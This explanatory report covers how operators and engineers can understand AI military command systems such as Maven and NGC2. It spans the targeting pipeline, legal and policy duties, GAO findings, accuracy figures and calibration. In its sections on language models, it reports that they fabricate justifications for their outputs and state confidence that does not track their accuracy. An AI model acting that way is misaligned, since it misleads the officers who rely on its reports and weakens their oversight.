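# What operators and engineers need to know about AI-enabled military command systems: explainability and observability

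## What is an AI-enabled command system, and who has to understand it?

An AI-enabled command system is software that uses AI to help a military headquarters or crew understand a situation, plan, decide and direct forces. The people who work with it are broadly either operators or engineers. Operators use its output during an operation, as watch officers, planners or targeting analysts. Engineers build, configure, monitor or repair it, as service members or vendor staff. How well either group can supervise the system depends largely on its explainability and observability. Explainability is how well a person can learn why the system produced a given output, and observability is how well they can work out its internal condition from what it shows and records.

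NATO defines command and control as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned and attached forces to accomplish a mission. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, an introduction by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues written largely at NATO's centre for command and control, says scholars often criticise that definition as circular. It also gives an alternative from 1999, in which command is the creative use of human will to accomplish a mission, and control is the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. Under that definition, the software belongs to control, and a commander remains answerable for how it works. Command and control runs in a cycle in which a headquarters observes what is happening, interprets it, decides, acts, and then observes again.

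Historically, staffs spent most of their effort on the first step, getting the data together. *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control* (Ellis, 2025) describes battlefield information sitting in single-purpose computer systems, in a platoon sergeant's notebook, or on a piece of cardboard. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that getting the data together took 97 percent of the time, leaving 3 percent for analysis (*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS).

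A decision support system is meant to reduce that imbalance. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines the AI-enabled kind by six functions. It takes in all sorts of data and organises them into one body of knowledge, generates information suited to a particular user, and lets users build their own displays. It also automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares the same knowledge with other headquarters, and exchanges data directly with older systems so nobody has to retype them. The output depends on the user. An air defender gets a list of flying objects that might be threats and of the units able to intercept them, while a logistics planner gets a list of the units most likely to run short of ammunition.

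### From a satellite image to a decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a road junction where a crew has parked a missile launcher. The image reaches the ground labelled with a time, a position and a sensor name. These details begin its provenance, the record of where and when a piece of data originated and what happened to it afterwards.

An image detector processes the image first. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a field artillery article on the US Army corps that pioneered the use of Maven for targeting, describes algorithms that detect missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in optical or radar images. After an algorithm processes images from a satellite pass, its detections appear as a live map layer for the whole staff, and the analyst sees each detection as a labeled box.

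The next step is fusion. A drone's video camera, a ground radar or an intercepted radio signal may also have provided reports on the same junction. The software must decide whether these reports concern one launcher or two, and whether another sensor tracked the same launcher an hour earlier. If the reports match, the software merges them into one symbol on the map. Further analysis can then cover many such symbols. According to CSIS, a former technical chief of Maven said that language models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns across time.

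The analyst selects the launcher as a possible target, and a recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or batteries that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the effect through the same feeds. Palantir, which builds Maven, says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

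The human chooses from a ranked list at the last step, but earlier choices have already shaped that list: how sure the detector must be before it draws a box, how close two reports must be before the system merges them, and how much a minute of delay counts against a kilometre of distance. Other people probably made those choices months before, in another building, and the list on the screen may not show any of them.

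### Two current systems

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone imagery. It now combines satellite images, radar, sensor telemetry, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence in one interface (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it used 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

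Maven has spread quickly. It had some 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An October 1 agreement opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard is now pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). NATO allies also use it.

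Many of these users don't work on targeting. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, built tools inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. One picked out State Department cables likely to affect the command's work, such as those about overflight restrictions. Another took about 15 seconds to summarize the past day's movements for the commander, including how many were late. The command's chief data and AI officer told Vincent that four or five people had previously needed hours to prepare that summary.

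Officials still measure Maven by its use in targeting. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in 38 days. In exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment. The published figures do not establish this, because they cover speed, volume and headcount but not how many targets the system or its users got wrong.

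The second system, the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is younger and is meant to reach from corps headquarters down to the individual soldier. It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with four shared layers. Ellis, who directed the Army's command and control modernisation team and then led the division that tested the prototype, explains them from the bottom up:

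- The transport layer moves data over radios, satellites and private 5G networks.
- The infrastructure layer, which Ellis usually calls the integration layer, gathers the incoming feeds and uses machine learning to triage, verify and sort them.
- The data layer holds the result where any part of the staff can reach it.
- The application layer contains the programs that soldiers actually open.

His example of the benefit is a red "X". An intelligence officer marks an enemy position, the artillery application shows the same X as a target, and the logistics application predicts resupply as the guns use up their rounds. Nobody has to copy a grid reference by hand, which removes a source of error. But a misplaced X is wrong on all three screens, so officers can't confirm the position by comparing them. The AI in the second layer also sorts the data before any soldier opens an application, so soldiers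 may never see, or be able to question, a report that it ranks too low.

The U.S. Army declared NGC2 ready to scale in July 2026, after a ten-month prototyping effort. Ellis was more guarded, calling it "functional but not optimized" (AFCEA, *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says*). I Corps, which oversees Army forces across the Indo-Pacific, is next to receive it. Its commander said in October that fielding NGC2 across the whole corps by the end of fiscal 2027 would depend on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

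Other countries have pursued similar systems, although less public information is available about them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments at the tactical and strategic levels. The systems differ a good deal, but all gather intelligence from many sources and use AI to support decisions, usually about targets.

### The kinds of AI inside

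"The AI" in such a system is really several techniques, and each is hard to see into for its own reason.

An image detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings adjusted during training. It returns a label and a score, and no single setting corresponds to a reason that an analyst could read. Track fusion software uses statistics to decide which sightings belong to the same object. Its rules may be readable, but once it has merged two sightings, the symbol on the map doesn't show that they were ever separate. An optimiser searches possible pairings of weapons and targets, or routes and cargoes, for the best-scoring one. An engineer can inspect every line of that calculation and still miss that the top two options were nearly tied, or that their order would flip if fuel counted slightly more.

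Language models pose a different problem because they readily generate reasons for their outputs. If an operator asks a model why it recommended a route, it generates more text, which may have little to do with how it produced the recommendation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications.

Agents are AI programs, now usually built on language models, that carry out a chain of steps with limited supervision. For example, an agent may query a database, read the result, choose the next query and draft a product. Mistakes are hard to trace in a long chain, because an error in the third step may be invisible by the twentieth, and a person who wants to find it must retrace the steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a project called Agent Network that uses such agents. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent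 Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon says humans will keep authority over targeting decisions.

### Who needs to know what

An explanation that suits one person involved with the system may be useless to another, partly because they have very different amounts of time. At the Army's July 2026 exercise, NGC2 cut processing time to under four minutes per target, whereas the planning cycle for US air sorties allows 72 hours. The times in the table are approximate.

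| Role | Main question | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is this detection or recommendation right, and what would show that it is wrong? | Seconds to minutes |
| Commander | How much weight can this option bear, and what does approving it assume? | Minutes for a fleeting target, days for a plan |
| Engineer | Are the feeds, models and links behaving as they did in testing, and if not, which one changed? | Minutes during a fault, weeks between releases |
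| Legal adviser | What information supports treating this as a lawful target, and how old is it? | Minutes to days |
| Investigator | What did the system show, to whom, when, and on what data? | Weeks to months after the event |

Operators mostly need explainability and engineers mostly need observability, and a system can provide either without the other. An engineer may have complete logs and every feed and model running, but still be unable to tell an analyst why the detector mistook a water tanker for a missile launcher. Or the analyst may see a highlight over the part of the image that triggered the detection, but no sign that the image is a week old. Legal advisers and investigators depend heavily on provenance, which exists only if someone records it at the time.

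The engineer who could answer a question may also be far away. Anduril, a defence technology company, leads the NGC2 work at one Army division and Lockheed Martin leads it at another, according to the U.S. Army, and more than 60 companies contribute to the programme. During the Iran war, Transportation Command instead put its data scientists on the operations floor, where operators could ask them about the tools in person. The data scientists had 24 hours to deliver a first working version of each tool, and produced about 33 applications in two weeks. Some of those prototypes are still in use, and later users may not have the people who built them nearby.

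Time pressure also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. CSET lists it among the human biases that AI decision support may worsen, especially under stress. For example, the people who once compiled Transportation Command's report by hand saw each entry and could notice an odd one. Even a careful commander cannot do that if he reads only the count of late movements in the 15-second summary.

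Researchers commonly use three levels of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, to describe what a person in any of these roles grasps. The first is perceiving the relevant things around you, the second is understanding what they mean for your purpose, and the third is projecting what they will do next. An officer who sees the launcher's symbol at the junction has reached the first level. An officer who also realises that the launcher is within range of a bridge the brigade must cross has reached the second, and one who expects it to fire and move before the brigade arrives has reached the third.

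The software is strongest at the first level. The third is harder because there are no models of human behavior as accurate as the physics used to predict, for example, the path of a shell. CSET also makes this distinction.

The same levels apply to the system itself, which is part of the operator's surroundings. A watch officer might first perceive that a radar feed is ten minutes behind, then understand that the launcher's position on the map depends on that feed, and then foresee that the next strike recommendation will send an aircraft to an empty junction.

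## What do law and military policy require?

Anyone who plans or decides on an attack has a legal duty to verify the target. No treaty adds a duty to explain the output of the software that proposed the target. Military policy goes further. The United States, NATO and Britain all want relevant staff to understand the AI they use. But these policies mostly concern understanding a system in general, and the most detailed American one covers weapons, not headquarters software. They also have less force than law, because the officials who issue a policy can usually rewrite it.

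### The duty to verify a target

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. The United States is not a party to the protocol. But *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, treats Article 57 as binding custom, which applies to states whether or not they joined the treaty.

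What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew under missile attack is required to check less than a staff with a week to study a fixed building. Even so, Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. US targeting doctrine more specifically requires officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a label inherited from a database. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about a school or other normally civilian object, it counts as civilian unless the attacker can resolve that doubt.

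There are good reasons not to read a right to an explanation into these duties. Article 57 concerns whether the building is a barracks or a school, not how the attacker reached that belief. Commanders have always relied on sources whose reasoning they could not inspect, such as an informant or an analyst at another agency. If fresh drone video shows a launcher at the junction, the targeting analyst can confirm it is there without learning why the detector flagged it. And because the duties exist to protect civilians, they give an operator no legal claim to an explanation.

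An operator may need an explanation when the software's output is the only evidence for a target. Suppose a system marks a house because of a pattern in thousands of phone records, and a camera over the house may neither confirm nor contradict the recommendation. The operator can then check it only by examining the records, their age, and how often the system has been wrong in similar conditions. If the system can display that information and the operator has time to read it, reading it is feasible, so the law requires it. If the system can't display it, the operator may have to wait or reject the target. The law therefore requires enough information, which in some cases only an explanation can provide.

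The United States softens the standard in one respect by regarding an attack as lawful if the attacker had a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. When that belief rests on AI output, the main difficulty is judging whether it was reasonable. An officer who knows how the detector performed in tests on similar terrain has much stronger grounds for trusting it than one who has seen only a score of 92 percent.

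US doctrine places a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who reviews a target using the same outdated data used to select it will not find the error.

### The American principles and the weapons directive

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which say it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" comes closest to explainability. It means that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An operator well trained in the detector's weaknesses may satisfy this principle, and so may an engineer who can produce the detector's training records, but neither necessarily knows why it marked a particular truck. "Governable" is closer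 to observability, since it calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

The principles began as a memo from the secretary of defense. For weapons, they gained more force through Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. The directive binds the whole department, although Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. Its main provisions for operators and engineers are these:

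- Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".
- The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.
- The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
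- The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests.

The requirement for explainable technology was new in 2023. In the original directive, the Department of Defense (2012) had asked only for "traceable" feedback on system status. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) linked the new requirement to the rise of deep learning, whose neural networks are often hard to explain.

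The wording requires staff to be able to explain the technology and its data sources, which is different from being able to explain a particular output. "Explainable by" also doesn't specify who must do the explaining, and that person could be an engineer far from the operator. Feedback on system status could show a watch officer that the radar feed is live without showing why the software ranked one launcher above another.

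It is also doubtful that the directive covers command software, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system does include those that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators or to prioritise selected targets, much as Maven does for an analyst. But the definition applies to functions of a weapon system, such as those in the console of a ship's air defences, whereas Maven is used in a headquarters and can serve many different weapons.

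The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people needed for self-sufficiency. The more natural reading is that Maven and NGC2 fall outside the directive. The directive's definition of an operator supports this reading, because it covers only a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which leaves out most planners and intelligence analysts. A lawyer could still argue that the definition of a weapon system covers software that sends targets straight to a launcher.

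Bringing command software under the directive would subject it to the rules on interfaces, training and testing, but it would still not get the senior review that new autonomous weapons generally need before development and again before fielding. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. In the second review, officials confirm that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way people use the system. This check is probably the directive's best protection against drift.

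### What changed in 2026

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy on January 9. It sets no requirements for explanations, logs, or what operators must understand. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, that power extends to the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09, since both are policy.

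Hegseth also told officials to judge AI tools by their usage and their effect on missions, and to base funding mainly on those measures. Usage is a poor guide to whether people rely on a tool appropriately, because an analyst who accepts every recommendation and one who checks each carefully may both count as active users. The strategy keeps the term "Responsible AI" but shifts its focus to models without ideological tuning or vendor restrictions on lawful military uses.

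President Trump followed on June 5 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which is addressed to the national security agencies and replaced the Biden administration's equivalent. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC says the memorandum removes guardrails (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

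The memorandum still requires agencies to test their AI and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This requires observability and, unlike Directive 3000.09, is not limited to weapons. The memorandum has no equivalent requirement for explainability.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews after that. Military Times still cited the 2023 version as current policy in mid-September, and no replacement appears to be public as of early December.

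The Joint Staff has also revised its targeting doctrine but has not released the text. Bloomberg reviewed the April 2026 revision, and NDTV published its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems, in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. Human monitoring would need better displays and more time than the doctrine's wording guarantees, because a person who did not initiate an action must work out the reason for it quickly enough to stop it.

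Since September 8, a new Pentagon instruction has required software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction covers AI that helps write software, and it does not require a record of which model version ranked a target.

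Congress has so far relied largely on reporting rules. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires the Pentagon to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act is more relevant to command software because it orders a department-wide team to develop a framework for assessing AI models, whether or not they are part of a weapon.

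The 2027 act is not yet final. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. The proposal's prospects look poor, according to Defense Daily's early December article *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

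### NATO, Britain and the European Union

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its six principles. It calls for AI applications to be "appropriately" understandable and transparent, with checks by NATO or its members. Each member can decide how much understanding is appropriate, and the principle is a political commitment that no court enforces.

Britain has the most demanding policy of the group. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts into practice principles from 2022. One of these requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and requires designers to build in the means for it. Because the principle covers outputs, it comes much closer to the analyst's question about one truck or one launcher. The ministry has accepted that some machine learning systems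 are hard to explain fully. In those cases it allows an audit of the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people accountable for it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has stronger rules, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. Providers of the high-risk systems that the Act does cover must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and must design them so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation of the AI's part in them. A company that sells the same product to a police force and an army may therefore have to give the police documentation that it does not have to give the army.

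| Text | Legal force | What people must know or be able to do | Covers headquarters software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binding law | Verify that the target is military | Yes, whatever tools the attacker uses |
| 2020 ethical principles | Pentagon memo | Understand the technology, methods and data sources | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Explain the technology and data, and see system status | Probably not |
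| January 2026 strategy | Orders from the secretary | Nothing specific | Yes |
| NSPM-11 | Presidential order to agencies | Monitor operation and outcomes, and correct them | Yes |
| NATO principle | Political commitment | Understand AI applications "appropriately" | Yes |
| JSP 936 | Binding within the British ministry | Understand the system and its outputs | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Interpret the output of high-risk systems | No, if the use is exclusively military |

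### How far the Pentagon follows its own policy

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review dated October 14, 2026. The review's criteria were six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which put the ethical principles into practice. GAO surveyed ten officials in ten parts of the department, each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The department had 378 AI uses on record in February.

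Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four told GAO that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story from NPR. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.

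Defence procurement requirements may matter most for explainability. A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, and contractors build to it. If the requirements don't include a log of model versions or a display of how old the data is, the contractor has little reason to provide one, and adding it later costs more.

Ten hand-picked projects can't represent all 378, and the officials were reporting on their own work. Some projects were at an early stage, so their officials may reasonably not have known who would monitor the finished system. The six officials who reported risks may have done so because they looked more carefully than the other four.

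GAO's department-wide figures are harder to discount. In 2022 the Pentagon set 64 tasks to carry out the responsible AI policy, and 29 were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The working council that helps the services solve problems with the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO they had difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

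Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. That helps explain why so much of the work stayed unfinished for four years. GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22.

### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's leaders regard delay as the greater danger. Hegseth wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and complains of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that speed "defines victory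 in the AI era". Delay may also reduce safety, because newer models are often more capable and robust, and a unit that waits two years for approval may fight with a worse tool. But neither the strategy nor the officials' public remarks include an estimate of the risks of delay or of imperfect alignment.

Critics testified on September 16, 2026, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that holds hearings but cannot pass laws. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. She wanted systems tested under realistic time pressure, including on whether operators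 can interrupt them and investigators can trace their decisions.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that people focus too much on how autonomous a system is. He would ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions apply to headquarters tools as well as weapons, so asking them would close much of the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment was less critical of AI itself. He noted that it can also help verify intelligence, and that before any software runs, humans decide how much civilian harm they will accept.

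Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of speed. Hegseth's memo mainly concerns how fast the Pentagon buys and updates AI, while Mysyshyn worried about how fast an operator must decide. A service could adopt a tool within a month and still give each analyst ten minutes per target. The two are connected, though, because engineers use the months before fielding to test a system with real operators and fix confusing displays.

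GAO and Owen Daniels, an analyst at CSET, argue that the military doesn't have to choose between speed and care. Daniels said that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, and the Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan that trust speeds adoption. That may be right in the long run, but Maven spread rapidly while the responsible AI division was short of staff, so adoption evidently doesn't have to wait for oversight.

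Records of errors in past strikes would help settle which risk is greater. Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon is checking target accuracy across its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties to Congress should state whether AI was involved, which current law does not specifically require. That may be hard for the Pentagon, whose inspector general reported in May that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm.

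## How far can the system's outputs be relied on?

The best-known public accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Pentagon data, which Military Times summarises. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The comparison with analysts comes from evaluations in the XVIII Airborne Corps. In 2026 War on the Rocks still described that comparison as the latest public test data, and said nobody outside the programme could tell whether the gap had since closed, widened or reversed.

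The figures also apply only to Maven's models for recognising objects in images, which CSIS distinguishes from the Maven Smart System platform. A logistics planner can't use them to judge a summary written by a language model. CSIS says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since 2024. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, credits Maven with "high accuracy". Some improvement is likely after two years of retraining, but neither description gives an analyst a measurement for deciding how much to trust a detection.

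### Average accuracy and accuracy today

Even an up-to-date accuracy figure would be an average. Suppose a detector is right 75 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in snow, and a third of the test images show snow. Its average is 60 percent, which is too low for clear weather and too high for snow. The analyst needs the accuracy for the current weather, terrain and sensor, and for whatever the enemy is doing to hide.

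Accuracy can vary greatly with operating conditions. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told The Wire China that algorithms good enough for use in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the green landscape of the Philippines. Early in the Ukraine war, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage. Scores recovered after the vendors retrained the algorithms on new images, including some of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. At sea, a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

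Camouflage also lowers the detection rate. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against unhidden targets.

The human figure of 84 percent is also an average, and analysts struggle with fog and camouflage too. A watch officer can't tell from the published numbers whether a person or the software does better in snow.

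### False alarms, misses and rare targets

A detector can miss a launcher or raise a false alarm over a water tanker. A single accuracy figure combines these errors, although their consequences differ. A missed launcher can still fire, while a false alarm may lead to a strike on the tanker's driver. Engineers can trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the detector draws a box.

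When targets are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose an area contains 100,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. A detector that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else will flag 90 launchers and 999 other objects.

| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
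| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy. But only 90 of its 1,089 alerts, about 8 percent, are for actual launchers. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate but find no launchers.

The result depends on the base rate, the share of all objects that are of the kind sought. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of launchers that the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then:

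Share of alerts that are right = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If one object in ten were a launcher instead of one in a thousand, 91 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. At one in a thousand, raising the detection rate *d* to 100 percent increases the share of correct alerts only to 9 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate *f* to 0.1 percent increases it to 47 percent.

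A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If it has the same error rates and checks every alert, the remaining alerts cover 81 launchers and about 10 other objects, so 89 percent of them are correct. But an inflatable decoy with a metal lining may fool both the camera and the radar, in which case the second check adds little.

A detector whose alerts are mostly wrong can still be useful as a prompt to look again. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia, yet in one raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Kraus also quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer who worked that way with the detector in the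 table would accept 11 other objects for every launcher.

Base rates also help explain why some officials would tolerate weaker algorithms in a Pacific war. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson relays the argument that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so almost any vessel still there would be hostile. That reasoning fails if friendly vessels are in the same waters.

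### Calibration

Operators often see a confidence score beside each detection. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 90 of every 100 detections scored at 90 percent are correct. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program reported 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, who blamed the training data.

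Engineers commonly measure calibration in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and stating 50 percent every time earns 0.25. For the expected calibration error, or ECE, engineers sort the N outputs into bins by stated confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

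ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in bin k, accₖ the share that were right and confₖ their average confidence. Consider three detectors that each label 80 of 100 images correctly:

| Detector | Confidence shown | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% on every image | 0.19 | 0.196 |
| B | 80% on every image | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | 90% on 80 images (72 right), 40% on 20 images (8 right) | 0 | 0.120 |

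Detector A is as accurate as the others but badly calibrated. B has a perfect ECE, but an analyst can't use its scores to find the 20 mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this weakness. C is the most useful, because the analyst can spend the available time on the 20 doubtful images. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score separates B from C, so a test report should include both.

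A system that was well calibrated in testing can also become poorly calibrated when the base rate changes. If engineers had tested the launcher detector on images in which half the objects were launchers, 99 percent of its alerts would have been correct, and they might reasonably have attached that figure to each alert. Over the area in the example, only 8 percent of alerts would be correct.

### When a language model gives its own confidence

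A language model's stated confidence is generated text, like the reasons it gives, whereas an image detector's score comes from the same calculation as its label. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models learn how people express certainty, which doesn't show when those people were correct. The experiments in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) support this. Inside the models, one pattern of activity tracked fairly well whether an answer was right, but it was almost unrelated to the pattern that governed the confidence the models expressed. Aligning the second pattern with the first brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. This fix requires access to a model's internals, which a military customer of a closed commercial model may not have.

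Testing whether a model's answers are correct does not show whether its stated confidence is reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and asked for a probability with each answer. Five of the models had worse Brier scores, where lower is better, than someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent confidence. The most accurate model got 82.7 percent right and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer got only 70.5 percent right but scored 0.105, because the volunteer had a good sense of which answers were guesses. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the newer models in the study were not always better calibrated, and the worst of the 15 was one of Google's most recent.

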